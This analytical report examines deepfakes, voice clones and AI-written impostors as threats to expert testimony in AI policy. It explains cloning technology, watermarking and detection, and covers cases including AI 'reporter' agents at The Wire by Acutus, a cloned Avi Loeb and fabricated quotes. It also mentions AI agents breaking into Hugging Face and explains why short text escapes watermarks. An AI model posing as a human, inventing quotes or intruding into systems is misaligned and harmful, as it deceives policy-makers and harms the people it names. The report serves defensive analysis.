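# Synthetic media and the authenticity of expert testimony in AI policy

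## What counts as authentic expert testimony

Expert testimony in AI policy is what scientists and other specialists tell policy-makers about what AI systems can do, how they fail, how serious the risks are and what might reduce them. Legislators, summit delegates and government advisers depend on it because few of them could test an AI model themselves. The term *expert statement* covers anything that reaches policy-makers as the view of a named expert, whether oral testimony, written evidence, a recording, a quotation or a signature on a letter.

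*Synthetic media* are text, images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person, with or without their consent. With these tools, a stranger can attribute almost any view to a scientist whom a parliament trusts, using material the scientist has already published.

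### How scientists' views reach policy-makers

A senator's aide might first meet an expert's views as live speech, video, a filed document, a blog post or a press quotation. On 30 September 2026, for example, a subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee heard witnesses on a July incident in which AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo spoke for five minutes and filed a longer written testimony, which the Senate put on its website. Two days later Kokotajlo (2026) posted the text of the talk and a video of the session on the nonprofit's blog, under the title *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. By then Liu (2026) had quoted the witnesses in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents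 After OpenAI Hack*, an article for the news site Tech Policy Press.

During the talk, Kokotajlo also read out passages from a statement on AI risk by a second expert, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, so the senators relied on Kokotajlo to convey Selsam's view accurately.

Other routes involve less contact with the person. Many legislatures accept written evidence from people they never call to speak, and a clerk may know the author only as a name and an email address. Organisers of open letters usually collect signatures online, and readers judge the letter by who signed and how many. Speakers at international summits address delegates from a podium, over a video link or in a recorded message. Scientific panels, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, combine the judgments of many researchers into one document, whose credibility depends on its contributors and the studies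 it cites.

When a briefing is private, outsiders have only the participants' accounts to go on. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) reported plans for such a briefing on 16 September with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The incoming chair of the homeland security committee is preparing further public hearings on AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

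### Why the speaker's identity carries weight

A senator who hears that AI models sometimes hide their goals cannot rerun the experiments behind the claim. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) writes that laypeople instead mostly "judge what to believe by judging whom to believe". In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a passer-by who hears someone in the street state a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which the passer-by understands but has never considered. The passer-by has good reason to accept it from a mathematics professor they know, and much less reason to accept the same words from a nine-year-old.

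Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments each one offers, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and each expert's track record. Credentials, interests and track records belong to a particular person, so they are useless if the name on the statement is wrong. Agreement also depends on correct names, because a fabricated endorser adds no support. Goldman doubts that even real endorsers add much when they only repeat a guru or a rumour. A listener could in principle judge the arguments without knowing who made them, but expert arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. A polished performance is also a poor guide, since a well-coached witness or a synthetic one can sound quick and fluent.

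Anderson is more optimistic and thinks that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can sort experts well enough. Her ladder of expertise runs from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders, and the weight of their testimony rises steeply near the top. An aide who receives a statement under the name of a prize-winning researcher can look up the researcher's degrees, publications and prizes in minutes, and they will all be genuine. An impersonator can exploit this, because the search confirms the researcher's credentials but not that the researcher wrote the statement. The fake statement may also damage the real researcher's credibility by Anderson's criteria, which count quoting out of context and repeatedly citing research that does not support a claim as marks against a person's honesty.

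Critics of this approach doubt that novices can apply such criteria reliably without expertise of their own. If the critics are right, a policy-maker has even less basis for judging testimony when the name attached to it is false.

Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that people who know an event may have been recorded on audio or video have a reason to report it honestly. Recordings also help a witness whom a newspaper misquotes, who can point to the video of the hearing. Deepfakes weaken that remedy because someone now has to vouch for the video as well.

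### Three separate questions

Doubts about an expert statement can concern any of the following:

1. Did this person say it?
2. Has anyone altered it?
3. Is it true?

Authenticity covers only the first two. The September hearing shows that these are separate from each other and from the third. There is no serious doubt that the witnesses appeared and spoke, but their words may still have been altered, even without AI or bad faith. Liu's report quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, as warning senators not to wait for a full system of AI governance "springing like a pain from the heads of Congress". This is presumably a garbled reference to Athena, the goddess who sprang from the head of Zeus, so the quotation is almost certainly not what Ohm said.

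Two witnesses gave different figures for the size of the same attack. Kokotajlo called the swarm of agents "about a thousand strong". Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, testified that roughly 1,200 agents had joined a shared message board and that about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. Both accounts may be true if Kokotajlo was rounding or counting a different group. Checking that would require the logs of the incident, because inspecting the video could not settle it.

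A forged statement can also be true. Suppose someone fakes a letter in which a professor warns that a certain model can write working cyberattacks, and the warning happens to be correct. A committee that gives the warning extra weight because it seems to come from the professor is still relying on a judgment the professor never made.

### How authenticity fails

The failures fall into six kinds. The examples in the table are all invented, as is their main character, Ruth Halloran, a professor who studies whether AI models resist shutdown.

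| Failure | Invented example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False speaker | A synthetic Halloran joins a committee's video call and testifies that no current model can copy itself to another server. | Halloran said none of it. |
| False words from a real speaker | Someone edits the sound of Halloran's conference talk so that models resist shutdown in "one test in five" instead of "one test in fifty". | Halloran gave the talk, but not with that figure. |
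| False signature | An open letter calls for a ban on AI models that anyone can download, and lists Halloran, who has never seen it. | Halloran did not endorse the text. |
| False supporting sources | Halloran's own written evidence on AI and virus design cites a study that a chatbot made up. | The statement is Halloran's, but part of its support does not exist. |
| False questioner | A caller with the cloned voice of a senator's aide asks Halloran for a rough guess at the risk of human extinction, then publishes the answer. | Halloran said it, but to an impostor and not as testimony. |
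| Genuine recording dismissed as fake | A recording catches a laboratory's chief scientist admitting that the company skipped a safety test. The chief scientist calls it a deepfake. | The recording is authentic, and listeners reject it. |

In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Norman Bukingolts (2025) analyses impersonation through three roles: an operator who runs the software, a target whom the software imitates and an audience that receives the result. Usually the expert is the target and the policy-maker is the audience. When the questioner is fake, the target is someone from the policy world and the expert is the audience being deceived. Halloran's half of that call would pass any test for synthetic speech.

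An expert's words can also be altered without a synthetic voice. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a review, includes real footage reframed by selective editing or deceptive narration. Cutting "in our simulations" from one of Halloran's sentences could mislead a committee as badly as a cloned voice could.

The dismissed recording is an example of the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a speaker gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake once people know that fakes are common. Gazis and colleagues also describe a slower effect, in which authentic recordings lose their force as evidence over time. A committee can therefore err by believing too little as well as too much, and a rule of rejecting whatever it cannot verify would benefit anyone who wants to deny a genuine recording.

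### How voice clones and talking-face videos work

A voice clone starts from a model already trained to generate speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one trained on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. Software first converts the speech into numerical codes, and the model learns to predict these codes from text. In one version, each second of speech becomes 12.5 frames, each with one code for the content of the speech and 15 for acoustic detail.

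To imitate someone, the user supplies about three seconds of that person's speech. Voice cloning needed fifteen seconds in 2020, according to Bukingolts. An encoder condenses the clip into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the voice separately from the words. The user types a script, the model predicts the codes for that script in that voice, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. If the user adds a transcript of the clip, the clone keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The smaller version of the model produces its first sound after about a tenth of a second. Anyone can download the model.

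Voice cloning doesn't take special hardware either. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) describe a model they released in November that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. They used voice-matching software to score how closely each clone resembled a sample of the real speaker. The clones averaged 81.2 out of 100, while second genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. The comparison favors the model, because Clark and colleagues had used the same software to score its output in training. On recordings from everyday settings, genuine speech scored slightly higher than the clones, 79.3 to 77.3. The results still weaken the case for verifying a witness by voice matching. The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning model, lists impersonation and attempts to fool speaker-verification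 systems among the possible misuses.

A talking-face video needs a picture and a soundtrack, and the voice on the soundtrack can also be cloned. In *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Microsoft that generates such video from one or more photographs and a speech recording. One network compresses portrait video 768-fold, which is possible because the photograph already supplies most of the person's appearance and the background, leaving mainly movement to store. A second network starts from random noise and refines it into compressed movement that matches the speech, including the movement of the lips, facial expression, head and upper body. A decoder then combines this movement with the photograph to produce the finished frames.

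The Microsoft system generates 42 frames a second on a single graphics processor, faster than ordinary video plays. Leading models of the older kind took several minutes to make five seconds of video. *Proxy Avatar Meets Low-Rank Caching* (2026) describes generating video in real time from one portrait on a consumer graphics card, with a choice of emotion. A single model can also produce both face and voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows how to make a video generator produce speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording.

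A single photograph omits the talking rhythm and habitual expressions that *Avatar V* (2026) points to, which only video of the person can supply. Experts who testify leave plenty of video. A five-minute opening statement contains a hundred times as much speech as the Qwen model needs, and it also shows the expert's face and mannerisms. Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* raises the same worry about courts, whose video records can be used to make deepfakes.

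In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Siwei Lyu (2026), a computer scientist who studies synthetic media, judged in January that fakes could already reliably fool nonexpert viewers on low-resolution video calls, which is how many remote witnesses appear. Forging prose and a signature is even easier, since it requires only a chatbot and a typed name.

### Hash, digital signature, watermark and detector

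A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Suppose Halloran's written evidence includes the sentence "We found no evidence that the model resisted shutdown", and the committee publishes the file's hash, which begins 9c41. A lobbyist then circulates a copy without the word "no". Anyone who computes that copy's hash gets a different code, perhaps beginning e07b, and knows that the files differ. The mismatch does not show which word changed or who changed it, and harmlessly re-saving the file in another format would also produce one.

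A *digital signature* is a code that the issuer makes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. If Halloran signs her evidence, the lobbyist's copy fails the check, though anyone who stole her key could sign anything in her name.

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical or signal pattern that a generator puts into its output so that software can later recognise it. A voice-cloning service might add an inaudible pattern to every clip it produces. A file without a watermark may still be synthetic, because not every generator adds one.

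A *detector* is software that estimates from the content alone whether a file is synthetic. It may look for lip movements that fall out of sync with the sound, or for odd regularities in the fine detail of an image. Gazis and colleagues call detection an arms race, in which new generators leave different traces and compression by online platforms changes the signals that detectors rely on.

Watermarks and detectors help to show whether a machine made a file, but not whether the named expert endorses its contents. A scientist who has lost her voice might use a voice clone to read her evidence aloud, and a good detector would flag the recording even though every word is hers. The detector would not flag a person impersonating her on the telephone, because the voice would be human.

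## Documented cases of faked experts and faked questioners

In April 2026 a fake reporter using the name "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asking for a comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen claimed to work for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the story's full title in advance, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only written questions and answers. It came from a general address for reporters, and web searches found nobody called Michael Chen who worked for the site.

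Calvin forwarded a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* appeared the following week, on 24 April, in Model Republic, the nonprofit's publication.

### How The Wire by Acutus worked

Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 full-length articles in less than four months, on topics including AI policy, Senate races, nuclear energy and pharmacy reform. Its operators advertised "expert-sourced journalism" but named no editors, reporters or owners. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector for machine-written text, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and the remaining three articles as human-written.

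A detector can be wrong, and Johnston relied on the maker's claim that Pangram almost never flags human writing. The site's code is better evidence. Anyone who opened the site also downloaded parts of its private editing software, including a box for background that the AI should use "when generating questions and writing the story", a box of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer" and a large button marked "Generate Story Draft". The button suggests that AI, rather than human reporters, drafted the stories, though Johnston reconstructed the workflow from these fragments and calls the result a best guess.

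The operators had also left open the story database, which logged how each article was produced. An AI reviewer checked drafts for news style, accurate quotes and sound sources, then listed problems and proposed corrections, which a human user presumably accepted or dismissed. In the median story, 44 seconds passed between the first and last problems being settled, and the story was published ten seconds later. The AI reviewer's overall verdict was "needs_revision" for 42 of the 94 stories, but the operators published all 42.

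Many of the quotes in the articles seem to come from existing web pages, but at least one expert did answer a request. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as "a production of a number of independent journalists". The article that quoted him, about hiring people for their skills, came out eight days before a bill on skills-based federal contracting headed to the floor of the House of Representatives. There is no sign that any member of Congress read it. If an aide had read it and called Fuller to check the quote, he would presumably have confirmed it, and the check would not have revealed that he was mistaken about who had asked for his comments.

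Johnston inferred that software conducted that particular exchange, based on the code's references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", the insistence on written answers and the absence of any real Michael Chen. The inference is strong, but nobody has published a log of an AI agent composing the email to Calvin or questioning Fuller.

PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that Chen also sought comment from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, in a February email about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI is an interested party, since Acutus had attacked it, but its account fits Calvin's and suggests that the emails had begun by February. Acutus also ran a piece on John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate, over remarks on a podcast about people burning down data centers.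 According to that piece, Acutus had contacted every client on the list of Sherman's separate video business to ask whether they would keep working with him. If that is true, an automated reporter can put people at risk of losing business for commenting publicly on AI, as well as collect quotes.

### Who was behind the site

The evidence connecting Acutus to political consultants starts with posts on X. Johnston found only four that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes as a source without mentioning any connection. Its articles often favored the interests of clients on Novus's public list, such as the drug makers' trade group PhRMA and an association of home builders in New Hampshire, where Hynes is based.

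Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, is also on the client list. Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if it stays independent of the candidates. The super PAC started in August 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Its main backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15% of the Acutus articles covered AI, and they tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments.

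Anyone can check these connections, but the two conclusions Johnston draws from them are less secure. The first is that Novus ran the site, which would explain both the odd mix of subjects and Hynes's interest in a publication that hardly anyone else had noticed. The second is that OpenAI's political allies were using it. Johnston qualifies this with "If I'm right", although the headline goes further and states that the super PAC appears to be funding the site. Johnston produced no contract, payment record or admission to support either conclusion. A public relations firm can have a client without doing everything on that client's behalf, and a writer who wanted to please the technology industry could have picked up the same arguments from the news. Landymore fairly calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

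OpenAI had not answered Landymore's questions by the time that article appeared. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* later reported that both OpenAI and Leading the Future had distanced themselves from the site, and that Acutus had published nothing since the exposure. The two organisations' on-the-record statements mostly concern their relationship with each other. In a 1 June statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations", and that the Brockmans had supported the super PAC in a personal capacity. A Leading the Future spokesperson told the news site Transformer that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

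Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* compared these denials with text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's advocacy arm, Build American AI. In May, Leamer had written that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When later asked who did what, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say". Also in June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts that posed as independent voices. The messages give good reason to doubt the denials about money and influence, and the admission shows that a vendor for the super PAC's advocacy arm had used covert tactics. Neither mentions Acutus, so who paid for it remains unknown.

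Plagiarism Today describes the site as a dismal failure that attracted almost no readers. That limits the direct harm it could have done. But Johnston noticed that its operators had explicitly allowed AI companies' web crawlers to copy it and had added a file that introduced it to language models as "independent journalism". They also offered every article free to other publishers. A legislative aide might therefore see an Acutus quote in a chatbot's answer or on another news site without having heard of Acutus, though nobody has shown that this happened.

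### An astronomer's double on YouTube

The people behind a YouTube channel called "Dr. Avi Loeb" went further than Acutus, which had used real experts' words, by inventing what an expert said. Loeb is a Harvard astronomer who drew wide attention in 2025 by suggesting that 3I/ATLAS, an interstellar object passing through the solar system, might be an alien spacecraft. From 24 November that year, the channel posted videos in which a synthetic Loeb, with a cloned face and voice, discussed the object. Tangermann reported in *Someone Used AI to Make a Fake Avi Loeb on YouTube* that Loeb had confirmed the videos were fake.

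The fabricated words were close to things Loeb had said. He has speculated that the object has an artificial origin while acknowledging that it is probably natural, but one of the fake videos was titled "3I/ATLAS Is a PROBE — New Data Leaves No Doubt". The forger kept the topic and the general direction of Loeb's views but removed the uncertainty. Someone who knew of Loeb only from headlines could easily have found this believable. The public likewise knows roughly which side many AI researchers are on but not how confident they are. A forger could make a researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten appear certain of it, and few policy-makers would notice anything out of character.

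Fans who knew Loeb's work noticed the fakes and sent him hundreds of emails about the channel over two weeks. The videos had visible flaws, including jerky movements and a background clock whose hands never moved. Loeb and the fans filed dozens of reports with YouTube, whose rules forbid impersonation. The channel was still up when Tangermann wrote about it, and YouTube had not replied to the reporter's questions.

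By then the channel had more than 1.4 million views, some of them from earlier videos. It started in September with health advice in Tagalog, including natural treatments for diabetes, from a man in a lab coat whom the videos called "Dr. Ricardo Reyes". Tangermann estimates that the channel could have earned between $14,000 and $42,000 if it ran advertisements, at one to three cents a view. Loeb thought money and misinformation were both likely motives. The switch from diabetes to astronomy suggests the motive was money, since an operator with a cause would probably have stayed with one subject. Someone who fakes experts for money has no stake in AI policy, but would have the same reason to fake a well-known AI scientist whenever AI is in the news.

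### The impostor at Science

On 19 June 2026 the news section of the research journal *Science* published an article on how the heartbeat affects the way the brain processes information. The byline named Caroline Williams, a British science journalist who writes about such subjects, but she was not involved. Someone had used her name and published work to sell the article to *Science* and had collected the fee.

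The impostor deceived scientists as well as editors. Williams discovered that the impostor had emailed researchers she had known for years, asking for quotes. One of them was puzzled by the tone but apparently still found the message convincing. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, recounts from Williams's public posts that two other quotes in the article came from stories by other writers.

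*Science* learned of the impersonation because the impostor also sent a pitch to *Nature*, its main rival, on 24 August. The pitch, about mental illness and the sense of one's own body, was plausible but rambling, and it neither linked to the studies it mentioned nor named any researchers. Even so, two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, needed several rounds of emails before they became suspicious. *Nature*'s features editor, Brendan Maher, then warned Williams, who posted screenshots on LinkedIn. An editor at *Science* saw her posts in mid-September, and on 16 September the magazine replaced the article, which had been online for 89 days, with a notice about the impersonation.

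John Travis, the managing news editor of *Science*, said "We were conned" in *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Fake Caroline*. He said his team and the people interviewed for the article had dealt with the impostor only by email. A telephone call might have ended the deception in June. Tom Zeller Jr., who wrote the *Columbia Journalism Review* article and runs the science magazine *Undark*, describes another writer who had sent a fluent pitch about a US military recruitment scheme of the 1960s. The editors pressed for a video meeting, and she eventually agreed to a voice call. By asking about the subject, they found that she did not know the material in her own pitch, without having to analyse her voice or prose.

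The evidence that AI wrote the impostor's messages is weaker than the evidence of fraud. After the fraud was discovered, *Science* ran the pitch and the first draft through Pangram, and the results suggested heavy use of AI. Cutts got a similar result for the email to *Nature*, but cautions that there is no conclusive evidence. Johnston used the same detector on Acutus, but here no exposed code supports the results. A human fraudster could have done all of this without AI, though more slowly.

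The published article was accurate, according to *Columbia Journalism Review*, so readers of *Science* who believed it learned true things about the heartbeat and the brain, even though they were trusting a journalist who had written none of it. The deception instead harmed Williams, who now wonders how many editors have put her on a list of writers to avoid, and Maher, who says that he has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. Williams says that UK police opened a case when she reported the identity theft but quickly closed it. Nobody had publicly identified the impostor when Cutts wrote.

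### Quotes that no expert gave

False quotations can appear in a reputable publication without anyone posing as an expert. The technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing quotes that AI had made up and attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a real person whom the site could easily have asked for comment. According to 404 Media, the editor apologised to him and to readers, and explained that the site's rules forbid publishing AI-generated material except as a labelled demonstration.

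Other quotes have come from freelance writers whose own identity or honesty is in doubt. The Toronto magazine *The Local* looked into one such writer and found a 2024 story about climate change memes that quoted "Juliet Pinto, a Professor of Psychology" at Pennsylvania State University. Pinto works at that university, but in communications, and she told the magazine that she had never spoken to any reporter about the research. The same story quoted a climate scientist at the University of California whom *The Local* could not find. In August 2025 *Press Gazette*, which covers the British news industry, questioned whether a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard was a real person. *Business Insider* took down Blanchard's articles within three hours. *Index on Censorship*, a magazine about free speech, withdrew a piece on journalists in Guatemala that quoted named experts with no trace online.

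Wholly invented experts are easier to catch because a search for them finds nothing. A reader who looked up Pinto, however, would have found a real academic at the right university and might have blamed the wrong department on a careless reporter. Only Pinto could say that the conversation never took place, and The Local learned this by emailing her.

Some predatory journals, which charge authors fees and do little or no real review, try to look respectable by publishing papers under the names of prominent scientists without their knowledge. In April 2026 the American cardiologist Eric Topol discovered that his name had been used in such a scam. A panel that searches the literature for evidence could pick up such a paper without ever dealing with the forger.

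### How much AI fakery fact-checkers see

Individual cases cannot show how common the problem is, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has counted the AI fakes in its own work. Its staff suspected AI in four fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated false content made up "nearly a quarter" of everything they checked. Fact-checkers favor claims that are spreading widely or could do damage, so this share does not measure how much of what people see online is AI-generated false content, but the rise is too steep to put down to chance.

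Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, examines how much of this material does harm. The researchers collected 112 examples from January 2025 to March 2026, which people across the UK had seen tens of millions of times in total, and applied a method for rating the likely consequences of false information. They judged that 94 left people with a substantially false or misleading picture and that the other 18 were wrong only on a narrow point.

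They then asked what might follow if people believed each fake. In 46 cases, or 41%, they saw a substantive potential for specific harm, such as violence, fraud, damage to health or a shift in political attitudes. In the other 66 they saw little or none, even though the collection was put together by professional fact-checkers, who have every reason to notice dangerous fakes. This larger group is easy to overlook in a debate about deepfakes.

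The 41% mainly measures potential harm. The researchers counted examples that had caused harm or added to the effect of similar claims, as well as examples that might do so. They describe the 112 examples as a snapshot, so multiplying 41% by a quarter would not give a reliable estimate of how much of Full Fact's work deals with harmful AI fakes. The figures cover fakery of all kinds, and none of the study's eight types of harm concerns evidence given to legislatures, although two are close to it: changes in attitudes to climate issues that affect policy, and changes in political attitudes more generally.

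### From newsrooms to hearing rooms

The cases described here took place in the press, in journals and on YouTube. In these cases, no one presented a forged statement by an AI scientist, such as Hinton or International AI Safety Report chair Yoshua Bengio, to a hearing, a summit or a scientific panel. Forged names on open letters and live impersonations of officials come closer to those settings.

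This offers little reassurance, because the known fakes came to light through lucky circumstances. Calvin happened to be suspicious and to know an investigator, whose work was easy because Acutus's operators had left their database open. Loeb has an enormous following, and some of his followers knew his views well enough to object. The fake Caroline Williams got past *Science* and was caught only after approaching a magazine where an editor knew the real Williams. A competent forgery of a little-known researcher, sent once to a single committee, would face none of these obstacles. If the committee never published it, the researcher might not find out about it.

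Hearings may have been less exposed to this kind of deception. A witness who appears in person before a Senate subcommittee, after weeks of correspondence with its staff, is much harder to fake than a freelancer known only by email. Deceiving a committee brings in no advertising revenue, so the motive would have to be political, as it seems to have been at Acutus. The closest parallel to the *Science* case is a committee that accepts written evidence from people it never meets.

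## The case for marking what machines make

A YouTube channel used Avi Loeb's face through no fault of his, and dozens of complaints had failed to get it removed. Experts cannot stop strangers from cloning a voice that is already online, and committee clerks do not have time to investigate every submission. The company that runs a generator is better placed to act because its software produces every file. If that software hid a watermark in each file, a clerk could check a suspicious one without contacting the expert, who would not need a signing key.

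A duty to mark AI-generated text would fall on few companies. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, lists nine of the most used chat services and puts ChatGPT first. The three companies on the list with proprietary models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now watermark at least some text. Google has done so since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic began in August 2026 and OpenAI in October.

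Companies have a commercial reason not to watermark their output if the law leaves the choice to them. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year and that the company had argued internally for roughly two years about releasing it. OpenAI released no text watermark until EU law required one. When Anthropic announced its watermark, many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. A company that watermarks its output risks losing such customers to rivals that don't, which is a good argument for requiring every company to do it.

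### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to hide a pattern in these choices. Treating tokens as whole words for simplicity, it works like this:

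1. The software combines a secret key with the words just written, and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split changes from word to word, but the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same split.
2. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word.
3. The model picks its next word using the adjusted scores, so green words come up more often than they otherwise would.
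4. Later, a detector that has the key recreates the split at each word of a passage and counts the green words.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to come next. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is not, a bonus of 0.62 raises the chance of "grey" from 50% to 65%. The bonus has much less effect when the next word is almost certain, as "Mathematica" is after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If a green alternative had a 1% chance there, the same bonus would raise it only to 1.8%. The sentence stays accurate, but it carries almost no mark at that point.

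People write without knowing the key, so if the two lists are the same size, about half of their words will be green. For a passage of *n* words, of which *g* are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

The numerator is the number of green words above the expected half, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. For a passage of 200 words, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the passage has 130 green words, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. If each word's color were a coin toss, about one in 75,000 unmarked passages of that length would have at least 130 green words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses a detection threshold of z above 4, which should give about three false alarms in every 100,000 unmarked passages.

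The true rate of false alarms is somewhat higher than expected because the z-score is an approximation, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns. Repetition raises the rate further, because a phrase that happens to contain many green words adds to the score each time an author uses it.

Claude's watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that gives no word a bonus and changes only the source of the randomness. Practical Ecommerce explains it with Google's example of a sentence that begins "my favorite tropical fruit is" and might continue with mango (50%), lychee (30%), papaya (15%) or durian (5%). In a simplified version, the software draws two candidates at those odds. The key and the preceding words give each fruit a score of 0 or 1, and the software picks the candidate with the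 higher score, settling ties at random. Over many sentences it still picks mango half the time, because each fruit scores 1 equally often. But the chosen fruit has a score of 1 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% without the watermark, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

This design addresses the complaint that watermarks make writing worse. Google tested the method on almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated the watermarked responses as highly as unmarked ones, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

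### Why short quotations escape

Thirteen green words out of 20 is the same proportion as 130 out of 200, but z is only 3/√5, or about 1.3. About one in eight unmarked passages would score at least that high. The surplus of green words grows in proportion to the passage's length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. At 65% green, a passage needs about 178 words for z to reach 4.

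Ruth Halloran's invented sentence "We found no evidence that the model resisted shutdown" has nine words. Even if a forger's chatbot had picked only green words, z would be just 3, and one in 512 human-written sentences of that length would score as high by chance. Changing the detector's settings can't fix this, because a sentence this short contains too little information.

Real text is harder still, since many of its words have no natural substitute. In Every's illustration, only eight words in a 55-word paragraph have one. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in the unmarked version. An unmarked paragraph would match seven or more by chance about once in 28 times.

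OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain, its method for watermarking text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company set its detector to flag 1% of unmarked text. At that setting, it caught about 80% of marked psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where writers have less freedom in their choice of words. The rate for written evidence on AI, which uses fixed technical terms and figures, probably falls between those for psychology and mathematics.

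Even a 1% false alarm rate matters when most authors are honest. Suppose a committee receives 1,000 submissions of about 150 words, 100 of them straight from a chatbot whose mark it can test for. At OpenAI's rates for psychology, the detector would flag 80 of those 100, along with 9 of the other 900. About one in ten flagged submissions would come from someone who had not used the chatbot. The committee could require a higher score before flagging a submission, but it would then miss more of the machine-written ones.

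Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, has said that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. She said the drafters discussed a length threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens (remarks relayed in Uuk 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). Most press quotations and nearly all open-letter endorsements are shorter than that.

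### Images, sound and video

A photograph has millions of pixels and a second of speech has thousands of sound measurements, so even a short clip has room for a strong mark. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, began with images. One neural network alters the pixels by amounts too small to see, and another detects the alterations. The designers train the two together on cropped, compressed or recoloured images so that the pattern spreads across the whole picture and survives common edits like these. For video, the software marks every frame. For audio, it converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. It then marks the picture and converts it back into sound.

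Rival companies have begun to use the same method. In May 2026, OpenAI started adding SynthID to its images alongside signed provenance records, and it runs a public tool that checks images and audio for its marks. Journalists can therefore test a suspicious photograph for OpenAI's mark without asking permission, but they can't test a letter this way.

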